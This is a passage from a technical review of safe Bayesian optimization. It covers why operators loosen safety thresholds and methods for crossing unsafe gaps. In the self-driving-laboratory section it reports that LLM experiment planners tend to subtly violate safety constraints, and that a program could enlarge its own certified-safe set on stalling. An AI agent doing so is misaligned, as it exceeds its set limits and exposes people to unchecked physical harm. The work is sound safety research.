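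1. The search stalls before it reaches the best safe settings.
2. The operator sees or suspects something better beyond the safe set.
3. Loosening is cheap, and other people rarely notice it.
4. Harm is rare, comes late or falls mostly on others.
5. The operator takes a run without violations as proof that the new settings are safe.
6. The search keeps the name "safe" after the change.

An operator might loosen the settings because the search has stalled, they suspect a much better result is out of reach, and the settings are easy to change. If others bear most of the harm, loosening can benefit the operator even when it does more harm than good overall. Nobody might reverse the change afterwards because the runs continue without incident and the method is still called "safe".

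### Stalls and suspected prizes

Safe searches do stall. In the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, 30 percent of runs with valid bounds and the correct norm never started. An unsafe region between safe ones can also stop a search, even if all its inputs are right. SafeOpt may hardly expand the safe region when there are many quantities to adjust.

Other searches run smoothly, giving the operator little reason to change anything. Cooper and Netoff (2022), in *Multidimensional Bayesian Estimation for Deep Brain Stimulation Using the SafeOpt Algorithm*, tested SafeOpt on a simulated patient with a brain stimulator. SafeOpt found the best setting as quickly as ordinary Bayesian optimization and was much better at avoiding bad ones. With three adjustable quantities, it needed about 30 trials.

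Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, tested Bayesian optimization on patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. For ten patients, a clinician set the highest permitted amplitude and ordinary Bayesian optimization searched below it. The first stage of the search, which used the simplest electrode arrangement, needed 15.1 settings on average. For seven patients, two of them from the first group, a version of SafeOpt had to find the tolerable range itself, and the same stage needed an average of 17.7. The two methods chose settings by different rules, so the difference of 2.6 is only a rough measure of how many extra settings caution required. Still, a clinician is unlikely to risk a severe side effect to avoid testing two or three more settings.

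The search may have gone so smoothly because the researchers had already removed one of its constraints, the slope limit. They acknowledge that this expands the safe set more aggressively.

The premise that operators suspect better settings exist beyond an unsafe gap is harder to assess. Safe trials cannot show whether such settings exist, so an operator must infer them from a simulator, a competitor's results or, for example, by extrapolating a trend that is still improving at the edge of the safe set.

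In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) used ordinary Bayesian optimization to find the stimulation frequency that best reduced muscle rigidity in two patients. For one patient, the best frequency was 155 hertz, the highest that the patient could tolerate. For the other, it was 185 hertz, the highest that the researchers tested. The researchers also asked the patients which of two successive settings felt better, side effects included. The patients' strongest preferences were for 70 and 89 hertz, which gave them around 80 percent of the greatest benefit. An operator who looked only at the rigidity scores would have had a reason to go past the upper limits, but doing so would have moved the frequency further from what the patients preferred.

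### How easily a change goes unnoticed

An operator can reduce the width factor from 4 to 2 by editing one number, and the larger safe set that results looks like ordinary progress. A starting point wrongly assumed to be safe produces a bad reading as soon as the algorithm tries it, but the effect of narrower confidence bounds doesn't show in the readings until one of the added settings turns out to be unsafe.

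Loosening is harder where other people control the settings. Ethics committees approved the protocols of both brain-stimulation studies, and a researcher would normally need new approval to exceed the approved limits. Large accelerators have protection systems that work independently of the optimizer. It is therefore plausible that caution pushes a small group tuning its own robot to loosen the settings, but much less plausible for a hospital or an accelerator.

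### Who gains and who pays

Suppose that loosening the settings brings a gain of 2, in any unit, and a 30 percent chance of a harm of 10. The expected harm is 3, so everyone together loses 1 on average. An operator who keeps the whole gain but bears only a fifth of the harm has an expected harm of 0.6, and so gains 1.4 on average. This operator would gain on average from loosening at any chance of harm below 100 percent, because a fifth of the harm is 2, the same as the gain.

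| Operator's share of the gain | Operator's share of the harm | Operator's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −1 |
| 100% | 20% | +1.4 |
| 50% | 20% | +0.4 |
| 20% | 20% | −0.2 |

The last row describes an employee who receives a fifth of the gain and bears a fifth of the harm. Loosening does this employee more harm than good, as it does for everyone together. With these figures, loosening benefits an operator overall only if their share of the gain is more than one and a half times their share of the harm.

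An operator's share of the harm from loosening a threshold is often close to their share of the gain. A doctoral student who crashes the laboratory's only quadrotor also loses the weeks it takes to repair. The LHC team stood to lose running time from quenches and gain it from fewer beam dumps. It weighed both and raised its beam-loss thresholds, so people can have good reasons to loosen limits without passing the harm to anyone else. A mismatch is more likely in a company where one department earns a bonus for yield and another repairs the reactor, or in medicine, where the patient bears the harm, such as a seizure.

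A penalty can remove the incentive. If the operator in the second row loses a further 5 whenever harm occurs, the expected penalty is 1.5 and the operator no longer gains by loosening the setting. The same penalty deters less when the change is harder to notice. If investigators trace only half of the accidents to the changed setting, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

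### What a clean run proves

A few runs without violations are weak evidence that loosening the settings was harmless, though an operator may conclude that it was. On the worst function in the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, 28.6 percent of runs with a width factor of 2 violated the threshold. At that rate, the chance of three clean runs in a row is 0.714³, or 36 percent. Suppose the operator initially considers a violation rate of 28.6 percent and a rate of 1 percent equally likely. After three clean runs, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 to 27 percent.

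Showing with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of runs violate the safety threshold takes about 300 runs without a violation, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. At 20 trials per run, that is 6,000 trials. The tetraplegic patient in the 2018 trial of StageOpt completed 564 trials in ten weeks, and at that pace would have needed about two years to complete 6,000.

The evidence is weaker still if the operator keeps changing the settings. In a hypothetical case, the true violation rate starts at 1 percent per run and doubles each time the operator loosens the settings, which happens after every three runs without a violation. The operator has a 63 percent chance of getting through the first four levels, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 percent, without a violation. The operator then moves to a rate of 16 percent after twelve clean runs, all at safer settings.

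If the violation rate were 28.6 percent, ten clean runs in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time, so they would be good evidence that the rate is lower. Nobody has tested whether people who use safe Bayesian optimization treat clean runs as stronger evidence of safety than they are.

Published papers that loosen the settings by fixing the width factor at 2 or 3 give up the safety guarantee but still call their methods "safe". This need not mislead specialists, because they know that the word refers to a family of methods and can look up the width factor if the paper gives it. Some researchers also state their departures openly, as Sarikhani and colleagues did with the slope limit. A hospital manager who hears only the name lacks this information. No known study has asked people outside the field how they understand the name.

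### Other reasons for loose settings

Narrow uncertainty bounds are the best-documented kind of loose setting, and practical necessity explains them more simply than temptation does. Valid bounds can be so wide that the search cannot begin. They also depend on a bound on the unknown function's norm, which nobody can reliably supply, so anyone who wanted to run SafeOpt on a machine had to choose a value without knowing whether it was valid.

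Necessity explains only part of the practice, however. The thesis behind the computable formula for the width factor appeared three years before SafeOpt, so researchers could have guessed the norm bound and calculated the rest from their data. According to Fiedler and colleagues, machine learning researchers have seldom used the result, perhaps because many did not know about it.

The two explanations also overlap, because bounds that prevent all exploration cause stalling. A researcher who settles on a width factor of 2 because the valid factor allows no progress is reacting to the method's caution, even though they make the choice before the run and may do so openly.

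The original limits may also have been too strict, in which case relaxing them on new evidence is a correction. Outsiders can mistake such a correction for loosening under pressure, since a team may first check its threshold only after the search stalls.

Operators also tighten their limits. On the first visit, Louie and colleagues tested frequencies from 10 to 185 hertz in steps of 5. A specialist programmed each one, watched the patient and could stop the stimulation. If a frequency caused uncomfortable side effects, the team stopped it and skipped all higher frequencies. For one patient, this ruled out everything above 155 hertz. The researchers kept that limit on a second visit four and a half months later, when the algorithm chose the frequencies, even though the patient's rigidity had been lowest at the limit.

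Sarikhani and colleagues dropped the slope limit but capped how far the safe set could grow. With the simplest electrode arrangement, the amplitude could rise by at most 1 volt at a time if the patient had reported no side effects, by 0.5 volts after a mild one, and not at all after a moderate or severe one. This cap was stricter than the formal safety threshold, which excluded only severe side effects.

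Roediger, Dembek and colleagues tested a different kind of algorithm in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming based on electrode location*. The algorithm's settings caused acute side effects in six patients (17 percent), and the team reduced the amplitudes.

These cases show that operators do not always loosen limits over time. They provide less evidence about the incentive argument, which assumes that harm is rare, delayed or borne by others. In all three studies, the discomfort came quickly and the patient could report it to the people in charge.

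### How people explore when a mistake ends the round

Psychologists have studied how people search under a safety threshold. In *Better safe than sorry*, Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016) paid 61 people online to find high values on unknown curves. For each curve, participants had 21 settings to choose from, ten trials and one setting they knew was safe to start with. A result below a red line ended the round at once, so they could earn nothing more on that curve. On average, half of the settings were unsafe.

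The researchers calculated SafeOpt's sets for every trial, with a width factor of 3, and compared them with participants' choices. The odds that someone picked a setting were about five times as high if it was in the safe set, nearly six times as high if it was a possible maximizer, but only about 1.1 times as high if it was a possible expander. Participants tried to stay safe and get good results, and they mostly ignored settings that could have enlarged the safe set.

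In a second experiment, 62 participants chose among 441 settings of two adjustable quantities. Five rounds had a safety threshold and five did not. People again stayed close to the starting point and showed no tendency to expand the safe set. They stayed fairly close even in the rounds without a threshold, so fear of losing the round cannot fully explain their caution. Nor did caution measurably protect them, since rounds with a threshold lasted no longer than they would have with random choices.

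Schulz and colleagues' conclusion that SafeOpt describes human behaviour well holds for the preference for safe settings but not for deliberate expansion, the feature that distinguishes SafeOpt from simpler safe algorithms. If anything, the participants were more cautious than SafeOpt.

This counts against the idea that people generally can't resist going past a limit. It doesn't test the incentive argument, because participants couldn't move the limit and bore the whole loss themselves. The calculation above also favours caution under those conditions. Ten trials may also be too few for anyone to become impatient with a stalled search. A test of the incentive argument would let participants lower the threshold, make someone else bear part of the loss, and compare participants' choices before and after a stall.

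### Defeated machine guards and drifting organizations

Factories provide much better evidence that people disable protection that gets in their way. Many industrial machines have a guard with an interlock, which stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Between 2003 and 2005, researchers working for Germany's statutory accident insurers studied how often people defeat such devices. According to DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organization, they consulted about 1,000 safety experts, who estimated that protection was defeated on at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines. Some of the tampering was permanent and some temporary, and people often did it to simplify or speed up the work. Most of the machines were recent models. In some cases the supplier explained how to defeat the protection and provided the tools.

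EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organization that follows workplace risks, describes a later German survey of 840 company safety specialists, run from late 2019 to summer 2022. The survey put the share of machines tampered with at more than a quarter and linked the practice to about 10,000 injuries a year. Management mostly tolerated the tampering, and the survey found a statistical link between that tolerance and accidents. Both surveys' shares are experts' estimates, and the questions may have differed, so the apparent decline may not be real.

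Poor design seems to be a major cause of workers defeating safety guards. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory spent two years studying why workers defeat interlocks on computer-controlled machine tools. According to *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, a trade article about the research, workers often found the guards impractical and a hindrance to their work. An article in the trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION argues that people defeat guards because somebody gains from it, and blames machine builders for creating those conditions.

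This evidence supports the premises that people are tempted to loosen burdensome protection and that others tolerate it. It also shows that the argument may not need the premise about harm to others, because a worker who defeats a guard risks their own hand. A small saving on every shift seems to be enough reason to do so when injury is rare.

Accident records can also miss tampering. DGUV reports more than 400,000 accidents from 1998 to 2004 on machines that were apparently in proper working order, which was 60 percent of all accidents on stationary industrial machinery. The insurers' statistics did not show how many of these accidents involved tampering.

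The comparison with safe Bayesian optimization has limits. A guard can slow a worker every day for years, whereas many searches end after a few dozen trials. The worker also knows that the job goes faster with the guard open, but an operator at the edge of an unsafe gap doesn't know whether anything better lies beyond it. On the other hand, an inspector can spot a missing guard more easily than a low width factor. The surveys make the incentive argument plausible, but they can't be used to estimate how many SafeOpt users loosen their settings.

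In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that pressure to cut costs and the wish to save effort push everyday work towards the boundary of safe operation, so that an organization can move towards danger without anyone choosing a large risk. Rasmussen drew on major accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. These cases illustrate the drift, but because he picked ones that had ended in disaster, they can't show how often organizations under the same pressure stay safe.

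*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights. Engineers and managers repeatedly examined the damage and judged it acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm that judgement. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Her study strongly supports the premise about quiet runs, at least in one organization. But Vaughan rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. On her account, people can loosen a limit step by step without the selfish calculation in the table above.

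### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, there may be nobody watching when a trial goes wrong. A specialist could stop the stimulation in the study by Louie and colleagues, but a self-driving laboratory has no equivalent safeguard unless engineers build one from sensors and automatic cut-offs. Software may also replace the operator and set the seeds, the threshold and the model's inputs.

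In *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey laboratories that develop materials such as gels and polymers. In their general design, people can edit the constraints while the system runs. They warn that large language models that plan experiments are prone to subtly violating safety constraints unless another tool checks their suggestions. Laboratories often run experiments in batches to save time. If a program starts eight experiments together in a region wrongly certified as safe, all eight can violate the constraints before the first bad reading arrives.

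A program suffers no harm itself, so the share of the harm it counts is whatever its designers enter. Chen and colleagues describe a practical laboratory agent as one that weighs scientific value against cost while controlling how often it violates constraints. If the designers encode the safety limit as a penalty of 5, then with the earlier gain of 2 and a 30 percent chance of harm, the expected net gain is 0.5 and the program runs the experiment. If they set the penalty at the full harm of 10, the expected result is a loss of 1 and the program does not run it. SafeOpt's certification rule prevents the program from trading safety for gain in this way, but only if the program cannot change the rule's inputs.

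Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, list unsafe operation among the typical ways an experiment can fail, alongside peeling films, short-circuited devices and failed analyses. They suggest handling all of these with methods that account for failures and constraints. Recording a peeled film and learning from it is sensible, but learning from a dangerous experiment after it has run comes too late to prevent the harm.

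They also suggest adaptive priors and more exploration when a search stagnates around a mediocre setting. In an ordinary search, this risks little more than wasted experiments. In a safe search that uses the model to certify settings, the prior also helps determine which settings count as safe. A program that adjusted its prior whenever progress stopped could therefore enlarge the safe set with no new evidence of safety. This loosening would be automatic and would not depend on the operator having any incentive to loosen the settings.

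King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns more generally that automated science could automate error and connect reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. But no known report describes a self-driving laboratory in which a person or program loosened a safety limit to restart a stalled search.

Such laboratories could supply the missing evidence, because their software can log every change to the settings and the state of the search at the time. Suppose a laboratory's searches are stalled 10 percent of the time, and its logs contain 20 changes that made the settings more permissive. If stalls had no influence, about two of those changes would fall in stalled periods. If fifteen did, that would be strong evidence that stalls prompt the changes. Someone would still have to check what evidence of safety the operator had at the time of each change to tell whether it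 was loosening or correction.

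## Reaching other safe regions with additional information

When a search has stopped at an unsafe gap, the operator can sometimes reach a safe region on the other side without loosening the safety threshold, but only by supplying information that SafeOpt doesn't use. The impossibility argument in the second section assumed that the algorithm had only a slope limit and could learn about an untried setting only by completing a trial there. Robots often aren't limited in this way, because their computers can monitor a trial and intervene before anything breaks. For other systems, the operator may have data from a simulator or from similar machines. Both kinds of information require new assumptions, which can also be false.

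### Switching controllers in mid-trial

SafeOpt uses only the final result of a trial. But a robot's trial may last several seconds, and sensors measure the robot's state throughout. The state is everything that determines how the robot will move next, such as the angle and speed of each joint. In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) used these measurements to test controllers that SafeOpt would have excluded.

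GoSafe's safe set consists of pairs of a controller setting and a starting state. A pair's safety value is the lowest value reached during the run, such as the smallest distance between an arm and a wall. The starting state matters because a gentle controller may be safe from rest but too weak to catch a robot that is already tipping over. Once the algorithm has certified enough pairs, it can identify the states from which it could still rescue a trial and the controller to use for each.

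The search has three stages:

1. The algorithm runs SafeOpt's usual search from the normal starting state.
2. When that search has nothing left to gain, the algorithm runs certified pairs with other starting states. These trials add to the states for which it has a backup controller.
3. When that stops helping too, the algorithm tries settings outside the safe set. If the robot reaches the edge of the states with a known backup, the backup controller takes over. If a run ends without a switch, the setting joins the safe set and the search returns to the first stage from there.

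Trying an unsafe setting is therefore no longer a violation, as long as the switch comes in time. The impossibility argument does not apply to GoSafe because that argument depends on counting every such trial as a violation.

Baumann and colleagues proved that GoSafe keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee. They also proved that it finds the best safe setting overall, to within the chosen accuracy, if a run with that setting stays among states for which the algorithm can learn a backup. A controller that takes the robot through unfamiliar states would trigger the switch to a backup every time, even if it performed well.

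They tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that turns horizontally and must balance a pole hinged to its end. The algorithm tuned two controller gains. It spent 20 trials on ordinary search and 100 on learning backups, then tried gains outside the safe set. It had to interrupt most of these trials, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never dropped. Constrained expected improvement, which allows violations, found a similar controller after 28 trials with ten failures in one run and 18 trials with seven failures in another. The researchers had given this method a longer length scale to speed it up, so the difference in speed is not due only to GoSafe's safety requirement.

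The pendulum experiment is the best hardware evidence so far that separate safe regions occur, but it doesn't prove that they do. A trial that GoSafe interrupts might have ended safely, so the gap between the two regions could be narrower than it looks, or absent. The runs also used a constant width factor, so the theoretical guarantee did not cover them.

### Collecting backups along the way

GoSafe is limited to simple machines because its second stage searches a grid of starting states, which becomes impractical when more than about three quantities describe the state. The robot arm that Sukhija and colleagues tuned has six. Their method, GoSafeOpt, drops the second stage and collects backup controllers during ordinary safe trials. If a controller has carried the arm safely through a whole run, it would also have been safe starting from any state along the way, because what happens next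 depends only on the present state. The controller can therefore serve as a backup for every state in that run.

During a risky trial, GoSafeOpt compares each new reading with the recorded states. With a safety threshold of 0, the trial may continue if at least one recorded state satisfies

ℓ ≥ K·(D + M),

where ℓ is the lower bound on the backup controller's safety value, D is the distance from the present state to the recorded one, M is the furthest the state can move between two readings, and K is a slope limit for changes of state.

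Suppose a backup controller keeps the arm at least 5 centimetres from a wall, M is 1 centimetre and K is 1. (For simplicity, the state here is just a position.) The trial may continue while the arm is within 4 centimetres of the recorded state, so at the next reading the arm is at most 5 centimetres away. The backup then takes over and keeps the arm at least 5 − 5 = 0 centimetres from the wall, so the arm doesn't go through the limit. But if the arm can move 2 centimetres between readings, it may be 6 centimetres away when the backup takes over, which is too late. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that M can be hard to estimate.

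In the simulated reaching task from the second section, GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best value the grid search found. About 99.9 percent of its 4,000 trials were safe, and the few violations happened during ordinary local search, not while testing settings outside the safe set. In a harder simulated task, GoSafeOpt had no violations, while constrained expected improvement averaged more than 15 per run.

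On the physical arm, the program checked for a switch 100 times a second, so a hand travelling at half a metre per second would move 5 millimetres between checks. None of the 150 trials was unsafe, which rules out violation rates above about 2 percent. In two of the three directions, the algorithm chose gains 20 percent above the manufacturer's, the highest it was allowed to try.

### Systems that nobody can stop in time

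Li and colleagues write that GoSafe's main assumption is that one can approach unsafe regions slowly enough to intervene. A single dose of a drug doesn't allow that, because once the patient has swallowed it, the clinician can treat the effects but can't replace the dose with a smaller one.

GoSafeOpt also requires that safety depend on the worst moment of a run, not on a total accumulated over the run. Suppose a patient can tolerate 10 units of a toxic drug. An infusion delivers 6 units, and then the program switches to a backup schedule that delivers 7. Either amount alone is safe, but the patient receives 13 units. Sukhija and colleagues exclude limits on accumulated totals for this reason.

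Switching to a backup can come too late to stop a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the reaction releases more heat. Suppose the cooling system can remove 50 kilowatts, and the material already in the vessel releases 40 kilowatts at 80 degrees and 60 at 85. Cutting off the feed stops the temperature from rising at 80 degrees, but not at 85. The algorithm would have to switch before the heat released exceeds the cooling capacity, and it can't identify that point from temperature alone because the point also depends on how much unreacted material is still in the vessel. A reactor could meet GoSafeOpt's assumptions if its sensors measured that material and the backup could cool or dilute it fast enough. Similarly, in brain stimulation, switching off the current may not end a seizure that has already started.

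### Learning the model from earlier machines

When nobody can stop a trial, data from other machines may still help. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) presents SaMBO, which learns the Gaussian process model from earlier tasks. The data could come from previous safe searches on the same robot under different conditions.

An operator usually starts with the same prediction for every setting and picks the length scale by hand. SaMBO trains neural networks on the earlier data to supply both the starting prediction and the kernel. Where those data are sparse, training pulls the model back towards an ordinary Gaussian process. SaMBO chooses that process's length scale and variance by checking its bounds against the earlier data for calibration (how often the bounds contain the measured values) and sharpness (how narrow they are).

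Narrowing the bounds this way doesn't loosen the safety requirement, because the narrower bounds are based on evidence from the earlier machines about how the safety quantity behaves. Rothfuss and colleagues report that SaMBO made safe searches faster on test functions and on a high-precision motion system without compromising safety.

The new assumption is that the earlier tasks are representative of the new one, and a handful of machines can't establish this. If the bounds held on all five of an operator's earlier machines, the operator could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that they fail on no more than 45 percent of machines of that type. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 machines without a failure. Thousands of extra readings from the first five wouldn't help, because they wouldn't measure how much machines differ from one another.

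### Certifying a region with data from a related system

SaMBO uses earlier data to build a better model, then updates it with readings from the new machine. Li and colleagues instead fit one joint model to readings from a related system (the source) and the new system (the target). In their preferred version, the target function equals the source function plus a difference, both treated as unknown. A source reading at some setting therefore gives information about the target at the same setting, even if the nearest target reading is far away.

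The example function from the second section shows how this lets the algorithm reach a separate safe region. Suppose a simulator gives a value of 2 at x = 8, well beyond the unsafe gap, and the modeled difference between the simulator and the real machine has a standard deviation of 0.6. With a width factor of 2, the lower bound at x = 8 is 2 − 2·0.6 = 0.8, so the algorithm may run a trial there without a seed in that region. If the standard deviation were 1.2, the lower bound would be −0.4 and the algorithm could not run the trial.

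Li and colleagues tested the method on synthetic functions and on recorded engine data. They aimed to map a function safely, not to find its maximum, but their algorithm certifies settings as safe in the same way as model-based SafeOpt. They compared it with a search that had no source data and with a meta-learned model based on the work of Rothfuss and colleagues.

| Method | Safe regions reached, one quantity | Safe regions reached, two quantities | Safe trials on data from a second engine |
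|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 1.79 | 2.77 | 93.6% |
| Meta-learned model | 1.22 | 1.07 | 76.5% |
| No source data | 1.00 | 1.29 | 95.4% |

The numbers of regions are averages over random functions. They favour the joint model because Li and colleagues kept only functions with at least two separate safe regions that were also partly safe in the source. The test shows that source data can make a region reachable when the two systems are similar there, but it does not measure how often such similarity occurs.

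In the engine data, the source was one engine and the target was a related one. The width factor of 2 should allow about 2.3 percent of trials to be unsafe if the model fits well, but the rate was 6.4 percent for the joint model and 4.6 percent for the search without source data. Nearly a quarter of the meta-learned model's trials were unsafe. It had only one engine to learn from, whereas the method is meant for several, so this result is stronger evidence that scarce source data is risky than that SaMBO is unsafe. The algorithms chose from existing recordings, so no engine was at risk.

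### Antennas that learn from one another

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (CoSBO) does something similar for mobile networks by copying ten data points from the best-correlated antenna. The tests covered 15 simulated networks (five city maps at three traffic levels each), with ten starting points per network. With well-matched antennas, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt alone, which could save about a week in a live network, where one trial can take a day. For beam width, the two methods' results largely overlapped, though CoSBO did better on average in the early trials.

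The researchers also copied data from the worst-matched antennas, whose average correlation was 0.15 for tilt and 0.39 for beam width. With these data, the search was about as fast as SafeOpt alone, so poor data need not slow it down. The tests did not count violations, so they don't show whether such data are safe to use. The researchers scaled each function by its true minimum and maximum, which the operator of a live network would have to estimate.

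Copied points have less influence as the antenna's own readings accumulate, but only where the algorithm has run trials. If the algorithm has certified a region as safe from copied data alone, the first sign of an error may be a trial that violates the safety threshold.

### When the related system differs

Trials near the seeds cannot show whether two systems agree beyond a gap. In the second section's example, the function g equals f up to 5.5 and then stays at −0.5. Suppose the simulator reproduces f exactly but the real machine follows g. Every safe trial on the left then matches the simulator. A program that uses those trials to estimate the difference between simulator and machine will get a tiny value, and more trials on the left will only lower the estimate's uncertainty. The program will certify x = 8 as safe, and the first trial there will be a violation.

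Li and colleagues expect that if the two systems are unrelated, a suitable model may perform like a search without source data. That is plausible when the readings near the seeds reveal the mismatch, but in this example they don't.

*Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023) partly addresses this problem by treating the correlation between tasks as unknown and widening the bounds to cover a range of plausible correlations. This helps when there are too few readings to estimate the correlation well. But the model uses the same correlation at every setting, so agreement between tasks at some settings still counts as evidence about the others. The operator must also specify beforehand how likely different correlations are.

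| Method | Information added | Reaches separate regions? | New assumption | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoSafe and GoSafeOpt | Readings during each trial, backup controllers | Yes | The switch always comes in time | The backup takes over too late |
| SaMBO | A model learned from earlier tasks | Rarely, in the tests by Li and colleagues | Earlier tasks represent the new one | The bounds are too narrow |
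| Joint model of Li and colleagues | Readings from a related system | Yes, where both systems are safe | The systems are as similar beyond the gap as near the seeds | Unsafe settings far from the seeds count as safe |
| CoSBO | Ten points from the best-matched antenna | Yes, in simulation | Antennas that match on one parameter match on another | Unsafe settings near the copied points count as safe |

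### Where the pressure to loosen goes

If a machine meets the method's assumptions, switching controllers removes much of the reason to loosen the safety threshold. The operator can find out what lies beyond the gap, and a bad guess only interrupts the trial. Some of the pressure may shift to the condition that triggers the switch. On the pendulum, GoSafe interrupted most of its trials outside the safe set, and an operator tired of interruptions could enter a smaller M to let trials run longer. An engineer can at least check M against the machine's recorded speeds.

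Related data create more opportunities for loosening. In the simulator example, reducing the expected difference from 1.2 to 0.6 opened the region beyond the gap without changing the seeds, the threshold or the width factor. If the operator makes that change because the search has stalled, it is loosening, even though it looks like an improvement to the model. The effect is much like declaring a doubtful seed, but harder to spot because nobody has to write down that x = 8 is safe.

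An operator can also keep trying sources until one gives the desired answer. Suppose each of 20 unrelated machines has a 10 percent chance of matching the new one near the seeds by luck while also showing a safe region beyond the gap. The chance that at least one of them does is 88 percent. A program that picks the best match from a long list, as CoSBO does, can be misled in the same way without anyone intending it. These are inferences from how the methods work, since none of the papers reports anyone overstating a similarity to restart a search.

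An operator can test a claimed similarity between machines before relying on it. The operator treats each earlier machine in turn as the new one and counts how often an unsafe setting beyond a gap would have been certified as safe based on data from the others. This requires records of what happened at unsafe settings, which will usually have to come from simulators or test benches.

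## Relaxing safety openly, with stated limits and recorded changes

An operator without a backup controller or data from a similar machine can still get past an unsafe gap by accepting some safety violations. Several methods let the operator state beforehand how many violations to allow. The search then no longer aims to keep every trial safe, but the people who would be harmed can learn the limit before the first trial.

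### Budgets of failures

The simplest limit is a fixed number of failures. Suppose the operator in the second section's example allows three and lets the algorithm try random settings between 5 and 10. Only the settings between 5 and 6 are unsafe, so the chance that three trials all fail is below 1 percent. If the machine follows the function g instead, which stays unsafe up to 10, all three trials fail and the search ends. This budget limits the number of failures but not how severe each one can be. Lowering the threshold to −0.8 led to about 20 trials inside the gap, but if the bounds are valid, none of them could fall below −0.8.

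Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, give the example of an industrial drill, where a few settings may break drill bits but the operator learns how to drill faster. They point out that a method that tolerates no failures would leave the allowed failures unused and miss better safe areas away from its starting point.

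Their algorithm doesn't need a safe starting point. Before each trial, it sets a required probability, between 1 and 99 percent, that the trial will stay within the limits. Successful trials lower this requirement and failures raise it, more sharply when few allowed failures remain. For example, if the requirement starts at 10 percent and the first of 100 trials fails, their formula raises it to about 18 percent when nine allowed failures are left, but to about 99 percent when only one is left. While the requirement is at or below 50 percent, the algorithm may jump to untested areas.

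Marco and colleagues tested the algorithm on two standard functions, with ten failures allowed in 100 trials. On the function with six adjustable quantities, it completed an average of 90 safe trials, compared with 68 and 61 for two constrained methods that had to stop once they had used up their allowed failures. On the function with ten quantities, it completed only 28, compared with 15 and 16. With 15 failures allowed, it also found a better controller than the other two methods for a simulated cart that balances a pole.

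The algorithm can exceed its failure budget, however. Once the budget is used up, the algorithm continues but requires each trial to have at least a 99 percent probability of being safe. Over 60 more independent trials, that allows up to a 45 percent chance of at least one more failure, even if the model is right.

A plain count of violations also gives small and large violations the same weight. *VABO* (2021) assigns each violation a cost that never falls as the violation gets larger, and caps the total at a set budget. If the cost is the square of the shortfall, one trial 0.5 below the threshold uses as much of the budget as 25 trials 0.1 below it. A budget of zero makes the problem resemble safe Bayesian optimization, and an unlimited budget makes it ordinary constrained optimization.

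### Rates and probabilities

An operator can also limit the share of trials that violate the threshold. If the length of the run is known, this is equivalent to a budget, since 10 percent of 100 trials is ten violations. Setting a probability of safety for each trial doesn't cap the total. If every trial independently has a 90 percent chance of being safe, 100 trials contain ten violations on average, but 42 percent of such runs contain more than ten.

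| Limit | Violations in 100 trials | What it leaves open | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of ten failures | Ten, if the method keeps to it | How bad each one is | A robot that falls on a padded floor |
| Budget of total cost | Many small ones or a few large ones | How many small ones occur | Product batches that miss their specification |
| Rate of 10 percent | Ten, in any order | Whether they come close together | Films that a user dislikes |
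| 90 percent chance of safety in each trial | Ten on average | The total in any one run | Mild, reversible side effects in many different patients |

The last two rows differ most when each trial involves a different person. A limit on the overall rate allows the hundredth patient to face a much higher risk than the others if the first 99 came to no harm. A limit for each trial caps every patient's risk at the same level. For death or lasting injury, neither limit is acceptable at 10 percent, and a tolerable one may be so close to zero that these methods cannot work with it.

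### A width factor that follows the violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents an algorithm that controls the rate of safety violations without a norm bound or a slope limit. Conformal prediction corrects a model's error bounds according to how often they have been wrong. The algorithm applies this to the width factor, which grows after a violation and shrinks after a trial without one.

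The algorithm keeps a running score, the excess e. After each trial it computes

new e = old e + η·(v − a),

where v is 1 after a violation and 0 after a clean trial, a is the target rate per step, and η is the update rate, which controls how strongly each result counts. The width factor for the next trial is

β = z((1 + e) / 2).

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For this step, the algorithm treats any e below 0 as 0 and any e above 1 as 1. An excess of 0 gives a width factor of 0, and an excess of 0.95 gives 1.96. An excess of 1 makes the bounds infinitely wide, so only the seeds count as safe.

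The operator chooses the accepted rate α and the number of trials T. The target per step follows from

a = (T·α − 1 − 1/η + e₁/η) / (T − 1),

where e₁ is the starting excess. For 100 trials, an accepted rate of 10 percent, an update rate of 2 and a starting excess of zero, this is (10 − 1 − 0.5) / 99, or 8.6 percent. The target is below 10 percent because the algorithm needs a reserve. A violation can still happen when the excess is just under 1, before the width factor becomes infinite.

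With these numbers, each violation adds 1.83 to the excess and each clean trial subtracts 0.17. If the first trial is a violation and every later trial is clean, the run continues as follows.

| Trial | Excess before the trial | Width factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (violation) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.83 | infinite |
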